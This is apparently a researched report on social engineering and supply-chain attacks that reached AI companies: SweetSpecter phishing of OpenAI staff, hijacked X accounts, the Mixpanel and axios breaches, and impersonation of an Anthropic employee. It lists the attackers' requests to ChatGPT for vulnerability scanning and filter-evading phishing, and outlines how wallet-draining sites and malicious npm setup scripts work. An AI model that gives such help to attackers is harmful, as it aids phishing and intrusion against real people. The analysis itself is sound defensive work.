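OpenAI published twelve examples of the operators' requests. Five concerned finding potential targets and weaknesses. The operators asked, for example, about flaws in various applications and how to find systems still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. They also asked which website management systems were popular abroad and how people build tools that scan the whole internet.

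Other requests came closer to an actual attack. The operators asked how to use a database-testing tool to place a malicious file on a server, and how to find ways into the systems of a prominent car manufacturer. They also asked for help with code that sends text messages automatically, in one case to numbers they specified. Such code could be used for phishing by text message, but OpenAI did not say what it was for.

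Two of the examples were directly about deceiving people. In one, the operators asked which themes would interest government department employees and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. In the other, they supplied a job recruitment message and asked for variations on it.

Variations help an attacker because filters and suspicious colleagues often catch phishing by noticing the same text in several inboxes. A job offer would also be a natural way to approach AI researchers, whom rival companies often try to hire, but OpenAI did not say who the recruitment message was for. None of the twelve examples concerns the email about ChatGPT problems, so there is no public evidence that ChatGPT helped with the attack on OpenAI's staff.

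OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to give the operators new capabilities, or directions they could not have found in several public sources. The company has an interest in this conclusion. It listed the operators' questions but not ChatGPT's answers, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion or tell which requests ChatGPT refused. Still, the conclusion is believable for most of the published examples, because Log4Shell had been public since late 2021 and explanations of how scanners work are easy to find.

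The social engineering requests are harder to judge. Anyone fluent in English can write five versions of a recruitment message, so the capability isn't new. But operators who write English poorly, or who need many versions, would save time using a model and make fewer of the mistakes that give phishing away. OpenAI's conclusion does not rule out that kind of help, and it applies only to its 2024 models, which OpenAI did not consider a material advance in exploiting real-world software flaws.

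### Who sent the emails

OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", which indicates where the group probably operates but not whom it works for. OpenAI's reference to a "credible source" reveals little about how strong the evidence was, since it used almost the same words about an Iranian group in the same report.

The public case for a Chinese connection began with research by Cisco Talos in 2023. In two decoy documents, the name of the last editor was in simplified Chinese characters, though someone could have planted those names. The operators also used a variant of Gh0st RAT, which is popular with Chinese-speaking hackers, and their attack on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. Talos concluded with only low confidence that the operators spoke Chinese.

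By June 2024, Cisco Talos had seen more attacks, named the group SneakyChef and raised its confidence to medium. The group's decoys now included what appeared to be scanned government documents that were not available online. Talos inferred from the decoys' contents, with low confidence, that the targets included the foreign ministries of Angola, India, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

Proofpoint confirmed language traces from the group's earlier campaigns, which targeted an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body.

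Talos did not state outright that SneakyChef had sent the emails to OpenAI staff. It mentioned Proofpoint's findings as a sign of the "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st, which could mean that several groups were using the program. The server evidence suggests a single group, because Proofpoint found that the new control domain had briefly shared an internet address with one from the 2023 attacks. A shared address is a closer link than similar malware, though unrelated customers of a hosting company can also share one.

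The name SweetSpecter is also confusing because Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used it in May 2024 for a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting access. Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter* describes a group that had been spying on governments since at least late 2022 and had reached at least seven government bodies. Unit 42 chose the name SweetSpecter because the backdoor resembled SugarGh0st. The two programs share some code and a way of labelling campaigns.

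| Name | Who uses it | What it refers to | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_SweetSpecter | Proofpoint | The senders of the SugarGh0st emails | Traces of Chinese-language operators |
| SneakyChef | Cisco Talos | A group using SugarGh0st since August 2023 | Probably Chinese-speaking, medium confidence |
| SweetSpecter | Unit 42 | A backdoor that resembles SugarGh0st | Its users serve Chinese state-aligned interests, high confidence |
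| SweetSpecter | OpenAI | The group that emailed its staff | "Suspected China-based" |

OpenAI seems to have treated the email senders and the spies tracked by Unit 42 as one group. Its report links to the work of Proofpoint, Talos and Unit 42, and it describes the group's earlier targets as "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia", which is Unit 42's wording. OpenAI may have had private evidence, but the published evidence is thin. Unit 42's group mostly broke in through known flaws in mail servers and other systems exposed to the internet, not by emailing attachments. OpenAI also wrote that SweetSpecter emerged in 2023, which fits the SugarGh0st attacks better than it fits Unit 42's group, which had been active since 2022.

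The distinction matters because Unit 42 had much stronger evidence linking its group to the Chinese state. That group shared infrastructure that, according to Unit 42, only Chinese state hackers used. Its operators also worked office hours in China's time zone and left comments in Mandarin in their tools. If a different group sent the emails, none of this evidence applies to it. The remaining evidence makes it likely that the senders spoke Chinese. It's also plausible that they had a state client, given how many of their other targets were governments, but the evidence doesn't identify that client.

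Fiegerman reported no Chinese response to OpenAI's specific claim, only the government's usual denial and its accusation that outside parties organise smear campaigns.

### Later sightings

No later SugarGh0st campaign appears to be public. Malpedia's *SneakyChef*, an entry in a malware catalogue, cites the Talos report of June 2024. The operators may have stopped, but they more likely changed their tools, since three security companies had described SugarGh0st or a close relative by then. However, they were slow to react to publicity. They kept using a control domain that the first Talos report had exposed in November 2023, and Talos still saw computers looking it up in mid-May 2024.

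The group that used the SweetSpecter backdoor remained active. Unit 42 gave it the permanent name Phantom Taurus in a report that Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* dates to 30 September 2025. The group was targeting governments and telecommunications organisations in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and in early 2025 it had begun to take information directly from databases as well as from email servers. Unit 42 did not mention any AI companies among the group's targets. These are the people who emailed OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI was right to treat the two groups as one.

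Other China-linked phishing groups have since appeared in reports about AI. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes emails sent to AI policy experts in 2026 by TA419, which Proofpoint tracks as a separate group.

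## Hijacked X accounts of OpenAI staff and its newsroom

Between June 2023 and September 2024, three OpenAI employees and the company's press office lost control of their accounts on X (formerly Twitter). The intruders used each account to advertise $OPENAI, a cryptocurrency token unrelated to the company, in order to get money from the account's followers. How they got in has never become public, so, as with the forum breach, it would be wrong to assume phishing.

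### The takeovers

Fraudsters used OpenAI's name on Twitter before they took over its employees' accounts. Tenable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams* describes a message that the journalist Zack Abrams received in March 2023 from a stolen account made to look like OpenAI's. Abrams wrote that about five such messages arrived every day. The account had the right name, picture and blue checkmark but the wrong handle, a warning sign that is missing when a scam is posted from an OpenAI executive's real account.

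Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, lost control of her X account on 1 June 2023, around 6:03 p.m. Pacific Time. According to VentureBeat, the posts asked her followers to send money to an address on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, to receive free coins. The posts soon disappeared, then came back minutes later with slightly different wording. They were up for more than 45 minutes.

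The next known case came a year later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account was hijacked in June 2024 and researcher Jason Wei's on Sunday, 22 September. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *OpenAI Twitter account once again hacked and used to promote scam token* places both about three months before the newsroom takeover. Bloomberg's date for Wei is probably right, since it named the day and reported the hijacking a day later, though Wei's account may have been hijacked twice.

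On Monday, 23 September, the fraudsters took over OpenAI's newsroom account, which the company had started using only that month. Peters, in *An official OpenAI X account was taken over*, put the first post at 6:24 p.m. New York time. Bloomberg reported that the posts appeared around 7 p.m. and that some users could still see them about an hour later. If both reports are right, the posts were visible for roughly an hour and a half, perhaps with a gap.

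Fraudsters took over Anthropic's main X account on 17 December 2024. Shahid (2024), in *Anthropic's X Account Hacked As Scammers Promote Fake 'CLAUDE' Token*, reported that they promoted a token called CLAUDE for about 30 minutes. Vasileva (2024), in *Anthropic X account was compromised to promote a crypto AI agent*, adds that a second post advertised Venti, an existing token linked to an automated X account.

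| Date | Account | How long the posts stayed up | How followers could lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Mira Murati | More than 45 minutes | Sending money to an Ethereum address |
| June 2024 | Jakub Pachocki | Not reported | Reportedly the same scam as the newsroom's |
| 22 September 2024 | Jason Wei | Not reported | Reportedly the same scam as the newsroom's |
| 23 September 2024 | OpenAI newsroom | At least about an hour | Connecting a crypto wallet to a fake site |
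| 17 December 2024 | Anthropic | About 30 minutes | Buying a token that the fraudsters then sold off |

There may have been a fifth OpenAI takeover. Futurism and heise's *Again* both cite the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph, which counted five in about two years, four of which promoted $OPENAI. All four takeovers in the table promoted $OPENAI, and neither outlet identifies the fifth.

### What the fake site asked for

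In the newsroom posts, the hijackers told "all OpenAI users" that they could claim part of the token's initial supply, and that holding the token would give them access to future test versions of OpenAI's products. The offer targeted people who liked ChatGPT, whether or not they cared about cryptocurrency. The hijackers misspelled the token's name as "$OPEANAI" in the first post.

The link led to a copy of OpenAI's website with a large button for claiming the token. When Peters clicked it, the site requested a connection to a crypto wallet, the program that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Engadget's *OpenAI's X account was hacked to promote a crypto scam* reported that clicking anything on the page produced the same request.

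Connecting a wallet normally reveals only its address and contents. The theft usually comes in the next step, when the site asks the owner to approve a transaction. The owner expects to receive the free tokens, but the approval lets the fraudster move what is in the wallet. Peters did not connect a wallet, and the other outlets only presumed that the site would empty any wallet connected to it. They were very likely right, since the site had no other obvious purpose.

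The fake site was still online after the posts were deleted, though visitors by then saw a warning that it was probably a phishing page.

Nobody has published how many people lost money in the OpenAI cases, or how much they lost. Fortune (2023) reported a similar theft of about $690,000 through the hijacked X account of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin's followers were much more likely to own cryptocurrency than OpenAI's, so the newsroom's 54,000 followers probably lost less.

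The takeover of Anthropic's account is a closer comparison. Based on public blockchain records, Shahid estimated that the fraudsters made around $100,000 from half an hour on the account. They reportedly held a tenth of the CLAUDE token's supply in several wallets and sold it quickly once other people started buying.

### The warning to staff and the public response

On the morning of 23 September 2024, a member of OpenAI's security staff posted an internal memo that warned employees about a recent rise in takeovers of their X accounts and included a guide to securing them. Someone took over the newsroom account that evening.

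Bloomberg learned of the memo from one anonymous person and did not publish its text. There may have been more takeovers than the press reported, because the memo described a rise and only Wei's and Pachocki's were public from that summer and autumn. But a security team might reasonably call two cases in three months a rise, especially if the second came the day before the memo. It is also unclear whether the memo covered accounts on other services.

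OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was aware of the problem with the newsroom account and was looking into it. OpenAI and X did not immediately reply to Peters. Futurism found no later explanation on the newsroom account. After Murati's account was hijacked in 2023, VentureBeat asked OpenAI for comment but published without a reply. Anthropic had also made no statement when Shahid's article appeared.

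This silence is harder to defend than OpenAI's silence about the forum breach, because here the people at risk could have acted on a warning. A follower who had approved the fake site's request might still have been able to cancel the permission or move the remaining money to another wallet. A post from the recovered account would have reached many of the people who had seen the fraud.

### How the intruders may have got in

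According to X and the account holders, intruders used several methods in some other takeovers from the same period. Some of these methods require no mistake by the account's owner on the day of the attack.

In January 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, X said the intruder had gained control of the phone number linked to the account, which had no two-factor authentication. Attackers often get a phone number by deceiving the phone company rather than the customer. McGrath (2024), in *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old*, reported that police arrested an Alabama man that October in connection with the takeover. None of the reports on the OpenAI cases names a suspect.

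Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, lost control of its X account the same month. It concluded that the intruder had probably guessed the password by trying many, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant's X Account Was Hacked in Brute-Force Password Attack*. Mandiant found no sign that the intruder had entered the company's systems.

An intruder may not need the password to take over an X account. The web developer Chris Coyier lost control of an account this way in November 2026. *The Idiot Files* (Coyier, 2026) describes how a supposed OpenAI manager sent a message proposing a collaboration. The sender had a verified X account and a believable LinkedIn profile, and suggested a meeting through a genuine scheduling site. After picking a time, Coyier was taken to an X page to approve an app. Approving it allowed whoever ran the app to post from Coyier's account. Two-factor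 authentication would not have helped, because the attacker never had to log in.

Coyier doesn't work for an AI company, and nothing links this attack to the earlier ones. But it shows that OpenAI's name is useful to fraudsters even when they haven't stolen an OpenAI account. The group that approached policy experts in 2026 used an Anthropic employee's name in a similar way.

The only clue to how the OpenAI accounts were hijacked is that Murati's posts disappeared and reappeared. If Murati or a colleague was deleting them while the intruder reposted them, the intruder had not locked her out, which would fit access through an approved app or a copied session token. But the intruder may have deleted the posts to improve the wording.

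### Careless staff or a weak platform

Futurism wrote that so many takeovers meant OpenAI had a nagging security problem, attracted an unusual number of attacks, or both. It did not mention the possibility that X accounts in general were easy to steal.

Many people with no connection to OpenAI also lost their accounts. Lara and Tiffany Trump, relatives of Donald Trump, lost theirs to token fraudsters in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Vasileva also lists McDonald's and the musician Drake. Even Mandiant, an experienced security company, was a victim, so it is difficult to treat a takeover as proof of unusual carelessness.

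The number of accounts at risk matters too. Suppose fifty OpenAI employees had accounts worth stealing, and each account had a 3% chance of being hijacked in a given year. Fraudsters would hijack about two of them in sixteen months, even if all fifty people were as careful as anyone else on X. The public count for that period is three. Both the fifty and the 3% are hypothetical because nobody has published the real figures, and without those we can infer little about OpenAI's staff from the count.

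X's decisions may have contributed to the hijackings. In March 2023 it stopped offering login codes by text message to users who didn't pay for a subscription. Mandiant blamed the hijacking of its X account partly on a change in X's two-factor policy and on changes in its own team. When SC Media tested X's defences, repeated failed logins did not trigger an email to the account's owner, so owners might not have known that someone was trying to guess their password.

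This explanation does not fit Murati's case very well. Her account had the blue checkmark of a paying subscriber, so she could have kept using text-message codes, though it is unclear whether she did. SC Media noted that users who didn't pay could still protect their accounts with an authentication app or a security key. If the OpenAI employees used neither, they skipped a basic precaution. One X user claimed that Anthropic's account had no two-factor authentication, but Shahid reported no evidence for this.

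Nearly three years after Murati lost her account, X announced a measure that might have prevented most of these frauds. In *Posting Crypto on X for the First Time?*, Kirui (2026) reported in April that X planned to lock any account automatically when it first posted about cryptocurrency. X was responding to phishing emails that looked like copyright notices. This is evidence that phishing had become a common way into X accounts by then, but not that anyone used it against OpenAI in 2023 or 2024. A lock of this kind would probably have stopped the newsroom posts within seconds.

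The newsroom takeover is the best evidence of a weakness at OpenAI, because the company ran that account itself, had set it up only months before, and had warned its staff that same morning. Even so, the intruder could have got in through X, a phone company or an outside tool for scheduling posts. The takeovers of staff accounts are weaker evidence. The public evidence shows that OpenAI's people were attractive targets on a platform where theft was common, but not that they were careless.

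### Why fraudsters wanted these accounts

The intruders' behaviour is good evidence that they had no interest in AI secrets. They posted an obvious fraud, which revealed the takeover to thousands of people and lost them the account within an hour or two. A spy would have kept quiet, read the private messages and perhaps written to colleagues under the employee's name. The fraudsters could have done some of this before posting, but no report mentions it.

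For the same reason, the public record is limited evidence about spying. Outsiders learned of these takeovers because the intruders made them public. If someone had taken over a researcher's account only to read it, the researcher might never have noticed.

An employee's following is valuable to a fraudster, so even an employee with no access to models or code can be a good target if enough people believe what that employee posts. Murati and Pachocki could plausibly announce a new OpenAI product, and a press account exists to make such announcements. Taking over the main OpenAI account, which had more than three million followers, could have done far more damage, but the smaller accounts may have been easier to steal.

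OpenAI could not require a security key on its employees' personal X accounts, watch for strange logins or cut off an intruder. Its mail filter likewise could not protect the private mailboxes that SweetSpecter wrote to. OpenAI could only give advice, as it did in the September memo, and staff who lost an account depended on X to get it back. It had more control over the newsroom account, where it could decide who had the password and how they logged in.

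### How far the takeovers got

In all four OpenAI cases, intruders took over an account, which is the fourth of the five stages. Three of the accounts belonged to individuals and one to the company. It is unknown whether the first three stages apply, since there may never have been a deceptive message. No report describes any loss of OpenAI's own material. Neither OpenAI nor the account holders have said whether the intruders read private messages.

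## Attacks on people outside OpenAI that reached it: Mixpanel and axios

In November 2025 and March 2026, attackers deceived people outside OpenAI in ways that affected the company. The first attack exposed OpenAI customer data held by Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The second brought malicious code into the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications. The victims of both attacks confirmed that social engineering was involved, but nobody has confirmed this for the forum breach or the X takeovers.

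### Text messages to Mixpanel

Mixpanel sells software that records how visitors use a website. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of the API that lets other companies' programs call OpenAI's models.

Mixpanel detected a smishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. It did not describe the text messages or say who received them. The recipients were very probably its own staff, because it reset every employee's password afterwards. Text messages go straight to a person's phone, so they bypass a company's mail filter.

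Another customer, the cryptocurrency tax service CoinLedger, passed on more detail from Mixpanel. According to Wyland's *Notice of security incident involving analytics vendor*, the attacker got in by text-message phishing and then used the "elevated permissions" of a Mixpanel account to export data. Mixpanel also told CoinLedger that it had restored "correct email ownership" of accounts. This suggests the attacker had changed the email address on at least one account, a common way to lock out the owner and receive password resets.

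The third account is OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The three companies agree on the outline, but each left something out.

| | Mixpanel | OpenAI | CoinLedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mixpanel learned of the attack | 8 November | 9 November | 9 November |
| Way in | Smishing | Not given | Phishing by text message |
| Data copied | Not mentioned | One dataset | Two datasets |
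| When the customer heard | Not given | Received its data on 25 November | 17 November |

The one-day difference may come from time zones, or Mixpanel may have noticed the text messages a day before it realised there had been a breach. More importantly, Mixpanel wrote of "unauthorized access" but never mentioned that data had left its systems, and it did not name OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the theft and stressed repeatedly that it had happened at Mixpanel.

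Mixpanel notified CoinLedger nine days after detecting the intrusion. OpenAI did not say when Mixpanel first contacted it, only that it received a copy of the stolen dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day, but by then its users had gone more than two weeks without a warning while a thief had their email addresses. Mixpanel announced the intrusion on 27 November but gave no technical information about it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*.

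### What the stolen data was good for

The attacker may have obtained the name and email address on each account, an approximate location, the operating system and browser, the website the user had come from, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the dataset contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or session tokens, so it did not advise anyone to change passwords or keys.

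OpenAI first described the affected people as API users. On 19 December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent a request to its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified these users at the same time as the others affected. OpenAI did not publish a total, though Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) refers to thousands of users.

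The data is useful for phishing because a fake OpenAI email is more believable if it quotes the customer's real organisation ID. Anyone who tricks a developer into revealing an API key can use OpenAI's models at the developer's expense. OpenAI warned users to expect credible-looking phishing and reminded them that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat.

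The data could also help someone deceive OpenAI's own staff. The sender of the 2024 SweetSpecter emails posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem. An attacker with the Mixpanel data could pose as a particular customer and give the right organisation ID, or use the name of someone who had written to the help centre. Nobody has reported such an attempt.

Other Mixpanel customers lost more data. Protos' *OpenAI, CoinTracker user data leaked after third-party hacked via SMS* reports that CoinTracker, another cryptocurrency tax company, warned its users that the attackers had also exported summaries of their transactions. The damage to each company depended on what it had sent to Mixpanel. An analytics service can count visits and clicks under a random number, without names or email addresses, and the attackers would then have learned much less. OpenAI did not explain why it had sent Mixpanel names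 and email addresses.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and later stopped using the company. It also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Dropping Mixpanel prevented another loss of the same kind but did nothing about the data the attacker had already copied.

Neither company named a suspect. Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity* cites a BleepingComputer report that the extortion group ShinyHunters was demanding money from Mixpanel customers. The group said it had 94 gigabytes of data on Pornhub's paying users. Mixpanel replied that it did not believe this data came from the November breach, since an account belonging to an employee of Pornhub's parent company had last accessed it in 2023. If ShinyHunters sent the text messages, its motive was presumably money,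 and OpenAI was just one of several customers whose data it found.

Evidence of follow-up phishing is thin. According to Rankiteo's *OpenAI Data Provider Mixpanel Wins Dismissal of Data Hack Suit*, a short summary of a Bloomberg Law report, a company called Zebraline Group reported a social engineering attempt linked to the breach and sued. The judge dismissed part of the suit but allowed Zebraline to refile its negligence claim. Rankiteo dates the breach to August 2024, more than a year too early, so its other details may be unreliable too. Jon Woodard, a California user, filed a separate suit against OpenAI and Mixpanel on 1 December 2025. He voluntarily dropped it but can file it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026).

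### A false company and a staged meeting

The axios package is a free code library that JavaScript programs use to send and fetch data over the internet. It is unrelated to the news outlet Axios. Developers download it from npm, a public registry of such packages. Google's threat researchers report over 100 million weekly downloads of its main version, while Microsoft (2026) reports over 70 million. OpenAI had no control over who published new versions of axios.

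The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, was one of the people who could publish them. About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him. Saayman later described the deception in a public post-mortem. Solar Designer (2026) copied much of it to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

The attackers had cloned the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace made to look like the company's own. Its channels contained LinkedIn posts, and its members included what he later presumed were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers. Saayman might have recognised the maintainers' names and assumed that his peers had already checked the company.

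The attackers then arranged a meeting on Microsoft Teams, which several people appeared to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan. He wrote that "everything was extremely well co-ordinated".

Willison (2026), a software developer, explains in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* why the last step works so well. He often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything as quickly as possible to avoid being late. The attackers had also spent two weeks building Saayman's trust before the false update appeared. The SweetSpecter attackers, by comparison, emailed strangers and asked them to open an attachment straight away.

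Other maintainers of JavaScript software reported similar approaches that failed, according to The Hacker News (2026). Caution can therefore defeat this method. But the attackers could fail with many maintainers and still succeed, because compromising one popular package was enough to reach a very large number of computers.

### Three hours of poisoned software

The trojan gave the attackers control of Saayman's computer and, through it, his npm account. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a software monitoring company, noted that the account had two-factor authentication turned on. This did not keep the attackers out, probably because Saayman was already logged in on the infected computer.

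At 05:57 UTC on 30 March, the attackers published a harmless package named plain-crypto-js, a name similar to that of a well-known library. Microsoft believes they did this to give the package a publishing history and attract less suspicion. A later version contained the malicious script. The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and at around 01:00 they published version 0.30.4 for programs that still used the older line.

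The attackers left the code of axios unchanged and only added plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that axios needs. When a computer installs axios, npm also installs everything on that list and runs any setup scripts included, without the user having to click on anything. The script in plain-crypto-js identified the operating system and downloaded a matching trojan for Mac, Windows or Linux. It then tried to delete itself and replace the package's description file with a clean one, so someone who inspected the folder later might find nothing wrong.

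The trojan contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds and could list files, run commands and install more software. Datadog Security Labs found that the Windows and Linux versions contained bugs and that the Linux one crashed in containers, the sealed environments in which companies run much of their software.

The project had released its previous version, 1.14.0, through an automated process that ties each release to the public source code. The attackers published theirs directly from Saayman's account, so it had no such link, which was the one visible sign of trouble. npm still accepted releases made the old way, even though the safer process existed.

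Outsiders detected the attack at around 01:00, some forty minutes after the first release. Several people posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. A collaborator known as DigitalBrainJS did not have the permissions to lock the attackers out. At 01:38 this person publicly proposed marking the two versions as unsafe, pointed out the deleted warnings and contacted npm. The npm registry removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

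### The link to North Korea

Google published its attribution the same day in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package in Supply* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). It blamed UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The trojan was an updated version of one the group had used before. Both versions checked in with their server in the same way, used the same unusual browser name and put further malware in the same folders. The attackers' server had also received connections from a VPN node (a relay that hides a user's location) that UNC1069 had used before.

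Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, which it calls a North Korean state actor. It linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to the group's infrastructure. The server was also rented from a hosting company that the group often uses, though many other customers use it too. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet overlaps with UNC1069, so the two names probably refer to much the same people.

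This attribution is stronger than the one for SweetSpecter. Two companies, each with its own view of the attackers' infrastructure, reached compatible conclusions within about a day, and the malware, unlike SugarGh0st, was not adapted from a program with publicly available source code. Saayman's account adds some support, because he recognised the deception from an earlier Google report on UNC1069. But Google had already named the group by then, which may have influenced the comparison.

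According to Microsoft, the group mainly wants to steal cryptocurrency wallets and cryptocurrency trading technology. Nothing public suggests that it chose axios to reach OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* calls OpenAI one of many organisations affected, and the attack also affected several components that Datadog maintains.

### How OpenAI's signing process ran the package

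Macs check where a program comes from before they open it. A developer signs the program with a certificate, a digital credential that identifies the developer. The developer also submits the program to Apple, which scans it for malware and approves it in a step called notarisation. OpenAI signed its Mac programs and submitted them for notarisation through an automated job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripted tasks for software projects.

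OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 on 31 March. The job had access to the certificate and notarisation material for OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding tool Codex. Anyone who copied the certificate could sign malicious software as OpenAI, which would make a fake ChatGPT update very convincing.

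OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The job called a piece of outside code by a floating tag, a label its publisher can move to a newer version at any time, rather than by a commit hash, which fixes one exact version. The job also had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have made it ignore axios 1.14.1, which npm removed within three hours.

The job also had to run while the poisoned version was available, from 17:21 to 20:15 San Francisco time on 30 March, when some engineers were probably still at work. OpenAI did not say when the job ran. A job that ran once a day at a random time would have had about a 12% chance of running in that period (174 of 1,440 minutes).

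A minimum age delays urgent security fixes as well as malware, unless someone makes an exception. It also relies on other people to install or scan a package first and report any problem. In this case, outsiders did so within the hour.

OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not copied the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the job's steps. This is plausible, since a job can install its packages well before it needs a certificate, but OpenAI did not publish the logs that would let outsiders check.

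OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, released new versions of its Mac apps signed with a new certificate, and worked with Apple to stop new notarisation under the old one. It also reviewed everything notarised with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. This is stronger than most findings of "no evidence", because an attacker who wanted Macs to accept a fake app by default would have had to submit it to Apple. The review does not rule out that someone copied the certificate and never used it.

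OpenAI announced this on 10 April, ten days after the attack, and gave users until 8 May to update. It did not revoke the old certificate immediately because that could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. A fake app signed with the old certificate would have lacked notarisation, so Macs would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning. The delay seems reasonable, though it left some risk for people who are used to overriding these warnings.

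Some users missed the announcement. One complained on Apple's developer forum, in a thread titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, that Codex had ended up in the Mac's bin overnight, and suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

### What OpenAI could control

Phishing training at OpenAI could not have stopped the text messages to Mixpanel or the fake meeting with Saayman. OpenAI had some influence over Mixpanel, since a paying customer can demand better security or leave, but it had no comparable influence over the maintainer of a free library. An attack through a supplier also doesn't require deception, as researchers showed when they entered Anthropic's systems through flaws in outside business software.

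Long before the attackers contacted anyone, OpenAI had made ordinary choices that determined what each attack could reach. It chose which customer details to send to Mixpanel, and because it sent no passwords or keys, the thieves could not use the data to log in to anyone's account. It also allowed a job with access to its signing certificate to install packages as soon as they were published.

After the axios attack, OpenAI began to roll out a minimum package age and software that checks where new packages come from. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the two employee devices infected in May did not yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the malicious package. This time the intruders did copy some credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced its certificates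 again and asked Mac users to update again by 12 June.

### How far each attack got

The five-stage scale gives different results for the outsider and for OpenAI.

| Case | Stage reached at the outsider | Stage reached at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Material lost: the attacker took over an account and exported customer data | No account or device taken, but the attacker copied data about OpenAI's customers |
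| axios | Material lost: the attackers took over Saayman's computer and copied his npm credentials | Malicious code ran in the signing job; by OpenAI's account, probably nothing lost |

In the Mixpanel case, attackers reached the last stage, stealing OpenAI's customer data, without carrying out any of the earlier stages at OpenAI. The evidence is OpenAI's own account. Mixpanel did not mention any export, but CoinLedger described a similar theft of its data. OpenAI received a copy of the stolen dataset, so its list of the exposed fields is probably reliable.

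The axios result is less certain. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that its systems were compromised, but it confirmed that one of its jobs had run the malicious package. If the machine that ran the job counts as a device, the attack came close to the fourth stage and may have reached it. OpenAI did not say whether the trojan started on that machine or contacted the attackers' server. Larsen and colleagues advised anyone who found plain-crypto-js on a machine to assume it was compromised and replace every credential on it. OpenAI mentioned replacing only its signing and notarisation material, which may have been all that the job could reach.

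## The impersonation of an Anthropic employee in 2026

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. In July, other policy experts received emails impersonating a former White House official and an economist. The known targets all worked on policy, and none worked at an AI company. Proofpoint, which also reported the SweetSpecter emails, attributes the February and July emails to a group it calls TA419.

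### Three borrowed names

Proofpoint published its findings on 1 October 2026. They were the first public report on TA419, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). Since at least April 2025, the group had targeted people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan with credential phishing.

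Headlines about the July campaigns often mention Anthropic, but the only known email in an Anthropic employee's name is the one from February.

| Date | Name the attackers used | Known recipients | What the email proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | A senior Anthropic employee, not publicly identified | One AI policy analyst at a US think tank | Giving feedback on military uses of Claude |
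| From 8 July 2026 | Lynne Parker, who had been principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office | Alex Engler and at least one other person | Joining an AI policy project or committee |
| Later in July 2026 | Heidi Crebo-Rediker, economist and foreign policy expert | Not public | Not stated separately, possibly help with a Senate report |

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. It is unclear whether they include the analyst contacted by someone posing as an Anthropic employee.

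*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the February email had the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The subject was timely because the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until 27 February to lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous lethal decisions and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused in a public statement, but said it strongly preferred to keep serving the armed forces with those two safeguards in place.

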